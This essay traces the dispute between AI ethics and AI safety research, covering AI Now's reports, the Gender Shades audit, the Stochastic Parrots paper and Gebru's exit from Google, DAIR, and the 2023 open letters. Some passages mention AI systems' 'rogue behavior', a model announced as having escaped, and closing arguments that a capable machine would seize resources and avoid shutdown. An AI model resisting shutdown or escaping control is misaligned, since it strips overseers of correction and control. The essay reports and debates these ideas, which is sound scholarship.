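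Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) published the AI Now Institute's third report, *AI Now Report 2018*, that December. Some of its best evidence came from De Liban's case. Arkansas had begun to use a program to decide how many hours of care disabled people would receive. The program suddenly and severely cut one woman's care to 32 hours a week, and she had no opportunity to contest the decision. It cut hours for hundreds of others in the same way, whereas a prejudiced or careless assessor might have harmed only some of them. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and won a ruling that the program was erroneous and unconstitutional, but by then people had already gone without care.

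Boston's plan to change school hours failed in a different way. The city built a system to optimise for healthier sleep for teenagers, cheaper bus routes and fairer start times for students of colour. But parents with children in two schools would have had to manage two very different timetables, which is hardest for people in jobs with inflexible hours. After a public outcry, the city never used the schedule, and the school superintendent resigned. In the terms of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the designers had chosen the wrong objective. Whittaker and colleagues proposed consulting parents first as a practical remedy.

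AI Now's leading recommendation in the report was that governments regulate AI by giving more power to the agencies that already oversee particular fields, as the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft. It opposed "a national AI safety body" because such a body would lack expertise in each field. Regulation by field suits a cancer program or a benefits calculator better than a general-purpose model, which one company may sell to hospitals, schools and armies. Several governments later founded central institutes to test such models. AI Now also asked companies that sell to governments to give up trade secrecy wherever it prevents an audit, as it had in Houston.

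Whittaker and colleagues wanted strict national laws on facial recognition and a right for communities to refuse it. They relied partly on a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. The report gives error rates of nearly 40 percent for non-white members and 5 percent for white ones, but this can't be right, because 40 percent of the hundred or so non-white members would be more than 28 people. The ACLU had found that nearly 40 percent of the *false matches* were people of colour, who made up about a fifth of Congress. That works out at error rates of roughly 10 percent for non-white members and 4 percent for white ones, which is a serious disparity but much smaller than the one in the report.

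The most noticeable change from the earlier reports was support for dissent inside technology companies. Google staff had protested in March after news of the company's drone work, and employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce had asked their firms to drop contracts with the immigration authorities. Whittaker and colleagues recommended protection for whistleblowers, a right for employees to know what they are building and to refuse to build it, and seats for ordinary staff on company boards. They also asked for money for lawsuits and labour organising.

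Safety researchers could use several of these measures, since an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous needs protection as much as one who thinks it is unjust. The report also contains a version of the funding complaint that puts the two agendas on the same side. It says that spending on AI development had accelerated for ten years, while efforts to ensure that systems are "safe and non-discriminatory" had not received the same resources. This complaint was about money going to the industry's own research and development, and it did not involve Musk or Bostrom.

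### 2019: bans and unions

In May 2019 San Francisco passed the first ban on facial recognition, after a campaign led by groups such as Media Justice, and two more cities soon followed. The founders therefore had successes to report at that year's symposium on 2 October. The AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019) lists panels on policing and borders, on housing, on welfare and on work. Two tenants from Brooklyn, Tranae Moran and Fabian Rogers, described opposing their landlord's plan to install a facial-recognition entry system. Abdi Muse had helped Amazon warehouse workers near Minneapolis win concessions from the company, and Bhairavi Desai led a union of more than 21,000 New York taxi drivers. Whittaker had left Google earlier in the year after organising protests there.

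Jennifer Lord, a civil rights lawyer, spoke about MiDAS, a system that Michigan had installed to detect fraud in unemployment claims. According to AI Now's founders, MiDAS was wrong 93 percent of the time and falsely accused more than 40,000 people, some of whom went bankrupt or killed themselves. The failure was partly technical, since a more accurate program would have spared most of them. But Michigan had also dismissed its fraud detection staff, who might have noticed the errors, when it brought the system in.

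The institute's fourth report, *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019), had sixteen authors, up from four in 2017. The first of its twelve recommendations was that regulators ban the use of affect recognition, software that claims to read emotions or personality from a face, in decisions about matters such as jobs, insurance and schooling. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett had surveyed the research and found no reliable scientific basis for such software. The report also called for a halt to facial recognition in policing, education, employment and other sensitive settings until adequate laws were in place.

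These demands rest on different arguments. Affect recognition shouldn't be used to choose job candidates because it doesn't work. Facial recognition often works, and better data can reduce its errors, but Crawford objected that such tools are "dangerous when they fail and harmful when they work," in a *Nature* article quoted in NYU Tandon's *AI Now symposium sends up a warning on harmful AI*. Even a perfectly accurate system would do the most harm to the people whom the police already watch and arrest most.

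This differs from technical safety research. A surveillance network that identifies every protester in a crowd is working as its designers intended. Making it more reliable does not help the protesters, and may make it more attractive to the police. A safety engineer could reply that reliability is still worth having when a system serves a good purpose, as in a hospital. Crawford and colleagues would probably agree, but they wanted the people affected to judge the purpose first.

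The report's labour section recommended that workers have the right to contest automated management, with help from unions. It cited warehouse productivity targets linked to chronic injuries, and pay cuts that apps imposed without warning. Some law moved in this direction, though unevenly. California had just passed AB-5, which required app companies to treat drivers as employees, but in 2020 the state's voters exempted ride-hailing and delivery drivers from it. On affect recognition, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 banned most uses of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools. Many other groups had campaigned on these issues, so it is hard to tell how much AI Now contributed.

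None of the 32 recommendations in the three reports concerns machines more capable than people. The 2019 report's most forward-looking recommendation, on climate, was that companies disclose the emissions from developing AI. AI Now's agenda had widened a great deal since 2016, to prisons, borders, housing and energy, but had not moved closer to the questions that long-term researchers were asking.

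AI Now's work had also become harder to separate from campaigning. Tenants and drivers know things about automated systems that the designers don't, and lawsuits in Arkansas and Michigan produced facts that no researcher had been able to get. But reports built around scandals can't show how often automated decisions are worse than the human ones they replace, the comparison Crawford and Whittaker had asked for in 2016.

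The Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, involved the public differently. In 2020 it convened 50 members of the public as a Citizens' Biometrics Council, had them question experts on facial recognition and similar technologies, and published their recommendations the next year. AI Now gave a platform to people already fighting a system, while a citizens' council also includes people who have no quarrel with the technology. The council's conclusions may therefore persuade a sceptical legislator more easily, but the process is slower and less likely to uncover a failure like MiDAS.

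### Safety and security since 2024

In 2019 AI Now was a research centre at New York University's engineering school. It now describes itself as an independent research institute, and its directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, both worked on the 2019 report. The institute's *Research* page lists twelve areas. Labour, inequality, accountability and biometrics remain from the early years, and newer areas include industrial policy, market competition, and safety and security. The institute co-hosted the People's AI Assembly in New York in October 2026.

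AI Now's recent safety work has mostly concerned military systems, infrastructure and computer security. In 2024 it published research on how to assure the safety of military AI and on the risks of using commercial models in war. An April 2025 report covered the danger that weakened safety frameworks pose to national security, and another that November argued that the rush to power AI was undermining the regulation of nuclear energy. *Double Agents*, published in July 2026, is on a subject that a technical safety group might easily have chosen. It argues that the AI agents organisations use to defend their computer networks can increase the risk of an attack.

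The institute's researchers still tend to hold companies, rather than AI systems, responsible for failures. When the *New York Times* published an article on the "rogue behavior" of AI systems in October 2026, Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist at AI Now, pointed to the companies' failure to follow standard cybersecurity practice. Raji and Dobbe had similarly shifted responsibility for the Uber crash from the machine to the managers. This correction is useful where ordinary precautions would have prevented the incident, but it does not explain why a model attempted something its makers had not asked for, which is what interests alignment researchers.

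Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, told *WIRED* in November 2026 that real safety concerns differ from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page. She pointed to risk assessment as an existing field with rigorous methods. Engineers use those methods on aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. They first define a system's purpose and operating conditions. Then they list the hazards, work out how each could arise, estimate its likelihood and severity, and collect evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to a tolerable level. A new use requires a new assessment. By this standard, a chatbot's good behaviour with office workers would give an army very little evidence about whether to use the same model to select targets.

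Such a procedure is hard to apply to a forecast of extinction, which usually concerns a machine that nobody has built. The machine has no defined use and no record of failures, so an assessor has almost nothing from which to estimate a likelihood. Long-term researchers can answer that the lack of an estimate doesn't mean the risk is low. Engineers assess disasters that have never happened, such as a meltdown in a new type of reactor, but they base the estimate on the known failure rates of pumps and valves, and nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network.

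Much then depends on who has to supply the evidence. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a new design is safe before it carries passengers, and critics don't have to prove that it will crash. If regulators applied the same rule to AI, a developer that could not rule out a catastrophe would have to hold its model back. Khlaaf's method would then lead to a restriction that many of the people she disagrees with also want.

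## Bias research: Gender Shades, the language-model paper at Google and DAIR

AI Now repeatedly asked governments and companies to let outsiders test automated systems. The best-known test of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), came out in February 2018. It examined commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had become interested in the subject when face-tracking software failed to detect her until she put on a white mask. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sold one of the programs.

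### How the audit worked

Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of IJB-A and 86.2 percent of Adience, two existing collections of faces for testing such programs. A program could misjudge every darker-skinned person in Adience and still be right 86 percent of the time.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and their members had a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to predict how skin reacts to the sun. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. They also divided the faces by gender, which made four groups. The smallest was 271 darker-skinned women and the largest was 385 lighter-skinned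 men.

In the spring of 2017, Gender Shades tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ on the portraits. The table shows the percentage of each group that the programs misjudged, along with the results for darker-skinned women when researchers repeated the test in 2018.

| | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
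| **Microsoft** | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| **Face++** | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| **IBM** | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

Testing skin colour and gender together matters because some errors don't show up otherwise. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so a test of skin colour that used only men would have found nothing wrong.

The gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error. IBM's program misjudged 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and only one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. The standard error of an error rate *p* among *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for the darker-skinned women is √(0.347 × 0.653/271), or about 0.029. Roughly two standard errors on either side give an error rate of 29 to 40 percent for darker-skinned women in photographs like these, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

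### What happened after the companies responded

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall. The second audit added Amazon, whose program misjudged 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos, a smaller firm whose program misjudged 22.50 percent.

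The improvement suggests that public embarrassment pushes at least the companies that suffer it to fix their errors. But the comparison isn't an experiment. It covers only five companies, and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. A company that expects the same test again can also tune its program to portraits of politicians, and only a test on new faces would reveal that. Still, the speed of the improvement makes it hard to argue that the original errors were unavoidable.

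An audit like *Gender Shades* can establish that a program made more errors with one group than with another, on particular photographs at a particular time. It can't show why, because outsiders do not see the training data. Buolamwini and Gebru did rule out one explanation, that the African portraits were worse photographs, by showing that the gap remained among the South African portraits alone.

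Gender Shades did not test whether programs can recognise a particular person, which is what matters most to the police. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms for this in 2019. Many of them falsely matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Error rates also cannot settle whether a shop or an employer should sort people by gender at all. The audit had to assume, as the programs did, that everyone is either a man or a woman.

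These results are nonetheless unusually hard to dismiss. Anyone with the portraits could repeat the test, and the gap between error rates of 34.7 and 0.3 percent is clear without a theory of justice. Technical safety researchers could have run the same test to check for distributional shift. Researchers who focus on long-term risks have seldom had such direct evidence.

### The paper on large language models

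By 2020 Gebru was leading Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Colleagues asked the team what risks to consider in large language models, which learn to predict words from enormous amounts of text. Gebru recalled in an interview with the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that she asked the linguist Emily Bender for a paper to send them. There was none, so Gebru and Bender wrote one with Mitchell and others.

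*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reviewed other people's research rather than reporting a new experiment. It began with the large amounts of energy and money needed to train large models. The people who suffer most from climate change often benefit least from these models. Floods threaten the Maldives and Sudan, for example, but companies were building few models for speakers of Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

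The paper next argued that even a very large collection of web text is not representative. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Filters can make this worse. One common method dropped every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which also removed pages where gay and transgender people wrote about their own lives. Bender and colleagues added that nobody can find the problems in a collection that is too large to document.

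They also objected to the direction of research. Rising scores on tests of language understanding were drawing effort into building bigger models, although a high score did not show that a model understood anything. They argued that a language model means nothing by its sentences and combines words according to how often the words occur together, "without any reference to meaning". People interpret a sentence by working out what the speaker means, so the reader supplies the meaning and may then believe that a mind is behind the text. They therefore called such a model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by probability. Gebru told The Markup that a parrot speaking coherent sentences is impressive but is only repeating things.

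The paper's last argument was that extremists could use language models to produce propaganda in bulk, and that fluent translations could hide serious mistakes. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Bender and colleagues recommended weighing the environmental impact and financial cost before building a model, and choosing and documenting data carefully. They also recommended supporting research on other approaches, but did not ask anyone to stop building language models.

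### Google's objection and two accounts of a departure

Gebru and her co-authors submitted the paper to a conference in October 2020. The following month, Google managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, explained the decision in an email to staff. He wrote that internal reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper only a day before the deadline, and that it ignored relevant work on making large models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team answered that Google routinely approved papers at short notice.

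Gebru said she would take her name off the paper if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed it and how. Otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. Google refused, and in early December it told her it was accepting her resignation immediately. It also objected to an email in which she had criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities. As TIME puts it, Gebru says she was fired and Google says she resigned. They agree on most of the events but disagree about whether an offer to discuss leaving amounts to a resignation. "Fired" seems closer to the truth, since Google chose the date without that discussion.

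The conference accepted the paper nine days later, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. Seven people had worked on it, and Bender (2022) named them all in a lecture, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. The published version lists four, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

Dean's scientific complaint had some merit, but missing references are ordinarily a reason to revise a paper rather than withdraw it. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. People at the 2016 symposium had reason to wonder how freely researchers could criticise the companies that paid them. Google's handling of the paper showed fairly clearly that its researchers could not do so freely, at least when their work questioned a product the company was counting on.

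### DAIR

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year after she left Google. It started with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford and Rockefeller foundations, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center. MacArthur had also supported AI Now. Gebru said in a *Scientific American* interview, *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), that research incentives should be "decoupled from corporations or the military". Foundation funding has its own constraints, since grants end and boards change their minds, but these donors do not sell language models.

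DAIR tries to start each project with a community's problem and to involve the people affected in the research. Its first fellow, Raesetje Sefala, used satellite photographs to study how apartheid still shapes South African towns. Official statistics grouped townships and wealthy suburbs together as formal housing, so nobody could use them to see whether the gap between the two was closing. Sefala and her colleagues labelled the townships separately and trained a program to find them. In another project, people who label data and moderate content for AI companies investigate their own working conditions.

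Gebru takes small organisations as her models, such as Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which builds tools to revive the Māori language on a modest budget. The approach is attractive and brings in knowledge that a laboratory would lack. However, it gives no way to decide which community should come first, and a problem that threatens everybody may have no particular community to raise it.

### The argument from eugenics

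Gebru later turned from the products to the beliefs of the people who build them. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why so many companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any mental task. Torres had once belonged to the movement the two criticise. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four broadly look forward to technology that will transform human beings or carry them into space. Rationalism here is an online movement for clearer thinking whose members worry a great deal about AI. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

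Gebru and Torres start their argument with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley, a president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the idea that humanity could transcend itself. Later transhumanists preferred individual choice and new technology to state control, but according to Gebru and Torres they kept the aim of producing superior beings and the habit of ranking people by intelligence. Several of the other movements developed among the same people, on the same mailing lists and with some of the same donors.

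On this view, people who promise paradise through AGI and people who fear extinction by it belong to one tradition. Both expect a machine with almost unlimited power and think the right people must control it. Gebru and Torres conclude that racism, ableism and other old prejudices remain widespread among the builders of AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps companies evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised people.

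Some replies dispute the grouping. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label tells us anything and objects to treating quite different philosophies as one movement. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already called the idea a conspiracy theory in 2023 and pointed out that transhumanism has left-wing ancestors too. People inside the supposed bundle disagree about important things, including whether anyone should build AGI.

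Other critics rightly say that an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation, and his followers built much of modern statistics, but that does not make the calculation of IBM's error rate any less sound. Similarly, Julian Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether a very capable machine would resist being switched off.

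Gebru and Torres partly answer this by claiming that the prejudices survive today and influence what companies build, which would matter even if the ancestry alone did not. But proving this claim about living people would take something like a survey of AI researchers or a comparison of products, rather than a history of ideas. Many people also came to fear AGI without being involved in any of the seven movements.

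Their practical advice does not depend on the history of eugenics. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols. Heidy Khlaaf recommends a risk assessment that also starts from a defined purpose, and she argues for it without drawing on that history.

### Gebru's position in October 2026

In 2026 Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel Prize, and gave a series of interviews. DAIR had responded to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and her view of such warnings had since hardened. On 1 October she said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that claims of existential risk were overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Two days earlier,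 the heads of several AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House.

She gave her fullest account to the Chinese news outlet The Paper, in an interview that the financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网, 2026) republished on 10 October. She called the White House event a performance. She argued that when a company announces that its model has escaped, people discuss how powerful the model is instead of how careless the company was. Meanwhile, they neglect data centres' use of water, the taking of writers' and artists' work, and the effects of chatbots on children.

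Gebru also doubted that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, was independent. She said that its funders include effective altruists such as Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, and that evaluators and company staff move in the same social circles. She wanted experienced cybersecurity specialists to evaluate the models. Independence is a reasonable standard for any auditor, but *Gender Shades* itself had a Microsoft employee among its authors, and readers trusted it because they could check the results.

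She would prefer many small organisations to build small models for particular jobs. She would not simply call for AI to slow down, because the phrase implies that AI has only one possible path and that companies are moving along it too fast. She approved of allowing time for thorough testing, but suspected that companies calling for a slower pace had other motives.

Gebru's strongest point is that a company should not escape liability by saying that the model did it. But her account of motives, like Crawford's remark about affluent white men, does not show that the warnings are false. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI more than climate change, and says he replied that only AI could kill every single person. Whether or not he is right, his argument is about how extreme the harm could be, and a reply needs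 to address that.

### Which claims about language models have lasted

The paper's warning that people would see a mind in text has come true. In 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, a Google engineer announced that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Gebru noted in Democracy Now!'s *2026 Right Livelihood Awards Announced in Stockholm* (2026) that the paper was not about chatbots, which companies now design to give the impression of a superhuman brain. Fluent but false text has also caused trouble. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

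The prediction about bias also still holds, though the bias is now less obvious. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like. The models tended to assign speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, and sentenced them to death more often in hypothetical murder trials. Training with human feedback had taught the models to say pleasant things about Black people when asked directly, but had not removed this prejudice. Newer models may do better, and researchers could check with the same test.

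The paper was right about the trend in energy use, but an important figure it cited was wrong. This was an estimate that developing one model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. In April 2021 a group that included Jeff Dean calculated that the search had emitted about 3.2 tonnes, roughly 88 times less, which supports Dean's complaint about efficiency. But cheaper computing has encouraged people to use far more of it. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030.

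Later research has challenged the language-model paper's claim about understanding more than its other claims. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on written lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They found that the model's internal activity encoded where the pieces were. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. This is evidence that a language model can do more than track which words tend to follow which.

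Developers now also train models by rewarding them for solving mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which favours text that is correct over text that merely resembles what people have written. Language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. "Repeating without understanding" is a poor description of this ability. One can still argue that a model lacks the intentions of a human speaker, but we can't infer much from that about what the model can do.

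Gebru disagrees. She told The Paper that the additions since GPT-3, a model from 2020, have not changed the underlying mechanism. As proof she cited American press reports that a military AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and that officers had prepared to board it before discovering the mistake. A false report does not show that the system understands nothing, since human intelligence analysts make terrible mistakes too. But whether or not the system understood ships, the officers needed to know how often its reports were wrong, and somebody should have measured that before they relied on one.

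## The open letters of 2023 and the replies to them

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of 2015, published another asking AI companies to pause training of their most powerful models for six months. The letter cited several works as evidence of danger, including the paper on language models that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and her co-authors publicly rejected the letter within days.

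### A pause and a one-sentence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause. If the companies did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. Work on weaker systems could continue.

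As part of its case, the institute asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate even the fulfilling jobs, build minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. The first two questions belong to social-impact research and the others to long-term research, so the letter was nearly as broad as the one of 2015. The institute's main complaint was that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

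Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff had written the letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who had helped write the 2015 research priorities. Most other signatories first saw the letter when someone asked them to sign it.

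Many signatories did not share the institute's priorities. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails, mostly to early signatories, and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a pause, and most did not foresee an apocalypse. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", but valued a public statement from technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Most interviewees were uneasy about jobs. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. The proportions may be different among the thousands who signed, because only about a quarter of the emails were answered and Struckman and Kupiec, who were students at MIT, had made a special effort to reach signatories there. Still, a signature was poor evidence that someone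 expected extinction, and some signatories worried about the same things as Gebru.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the next statement, which was much narrower. Its single sentence was that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had deliberately left superintelligence out of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* seven years earlier.

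Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argued in the press release that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19 and that governments should build institutions for AI before they needed them. He also wanted governments to deal with misinformation and other immediate risks. But the sentence contained no proposal for a law, budget or pause, so a chief executive could sign it without changing the company's plans.

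*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the machine-learning site fast.ai, took up this point. It argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that if the executives really believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but it has less force against Hendrycks, because preparation has to start before a danger is imminent.

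### Gebru, Hinton and *Nature*

Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors answered the pause letter on 31 March, on the website of DAIR, Gebru's institute. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they supported labels for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021, but dismissed much of the rest as "fearmongering and AI hype". In their view, the letter addressed none of the harms already occurring, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

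Gebru and colleagues also thought that talk of powerful digital minds obscured who was responsible. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and be accountable for their products' outputs. The Future of Life Institute had written of giving society a chance to adapt. Gebru and colleagues replied that society need not adapt to a path that companies had chosen for profit.

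"None" was too strong, because the institute had asked about propaganda and jobs, proposed liability for harm, and said such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders", words that Gebru and colleagues quoted with approval. But the letter did not mention discrimination, a main subject of the paper it cited. In its answers to critics, published the same day, the institute listed discrimination, effects on labour and the concentration of economic power as serious harms, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive".

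Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google that spring so he could speak freely. He told PBS that many others were already discussing bias and unemployment, and that he wanted to talk about machines taking control. On CNN he said that Gebru's ideas were less "existentially serious" than the prospect of machines taking control. When a journalist asked whether he stood by the remark, he answered that replacement by smarter machines was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). He added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works mainly on AI safety, later complained in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that Gebru and Torres had quoted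 Hinton's comparison but left out what he added.

Hinton ranked harms by how extreme they could be, while his critics ranked them by how certain they were. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science" and asked people to focus on today's problems.

The journal *Nature* took the same side in a June editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editorial complained that stories of doom fuel a race between nations, which benefits technology companies, and that a narrow group of executives and technologists had come to dominate the discussion and exclude others. The institute had also complained of a race, so both sides thought the competition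 was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether warnings made it worse.

### The distraction argument

Much of this criticism relies on the distraction argument, which Kate Crawford had made in 2016. It can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The attention and money available for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
2. Warnings about future risks draw some of that attention and money away from present harms.
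3. Present harms are more certain than future ones.
4. Therefore people should give future risks less attention and money, and present harms more.

The argument can hold even if future risks are real and not every dollar for one cause comes from the other. Suppose a legislature has time for only one AI bill in a session, and the law it passes covers only models more capable than any yet built. That law does nothing for a man whom the police wrongly arrest because of a facial-recognition error, and the next chance to pass one may be years away. His loss is certain, and he had little say in choosing the priority. This is probably the strongest form of the argument, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that such a law could in principle be a distraction.

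Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had questioned the first premise five years before the letters. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), she considered each scarce resource separately. Much of the money for research on advanced AI came from donors such as Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, who probably would not have spent it on present problems. She compared the funding to "two growing pies" that barely overlapped. Few researchers had moved from one field to the other, and the fields tended to attract different people.

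Krakovna largely agreed with the critics about media attention. She thought articles about advanced AI were mostly alarmist, and would have been "very happy" if journalists had stopped writing about superintelligence and covered the safety and ethics of existing systems instead. But in 2023 her institute sought as much publicity for its letter as it could.

Her point about money is convincing for private donors with fixed interests, but less so for governments. The pause letter called for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research", and a minister who funds that research could have spent the money on audits of welfare software instead. By 2023 the first premise therefore applied more to public budgets and legislators' time than it had to Musk's grants.

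The second premise concerns whether attention to safety reduces attention to ethics. Häggström described two possibilities. If total attention to AI's effects is fixed, ethics loses whatever attention safety gains. But a warning about extinction may also interest people in AI's effects generally, and some of that interest may go to ethics. Ethics gains attention only if the total rises by more than attention to safety does. If newspapers print 100 more articles on extinction but only 80 more on AI's dangers altogether, coverage of ethics falls by 20 articles. If the total rises by 130, coverage of ethics grows by 30.

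Distraction therefore requires *k* to be less than 1, which can only be established with evidence. Early evidence pointed the other way. Häggström cites a study that found more attention and resources for AI ethics after the letters, although ChatGPT might have produced that increase anyway. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments that found no consistent distraction among the public.

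Swoboda and colleagues looked at politics and business. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The second premise predicts the opposite, though this is only one state. They also doubted that fear of extinction had attracted investors. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the popularity of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the legislation.

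The third premise is true, since courts and auditors have documented discrimination by software, while extinction caused by AI remains hypothetical. How much this matters depends on whether the future risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, called it a "ghost story". If she is right, money spent on it is wasted even if no one else loses funding.

Häggström argued in three steps that the risk is real. First, evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible mind, so people can probably build a machine that far exceeds them in the abilities needed to take power. Second, this may happen soon. An ambitious forecast in 2020 had put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. Häggström wanted to stop calling the subject "long-term". Third, such a machine could have almost any goal, and whatever the goal,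 it would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being turned off.

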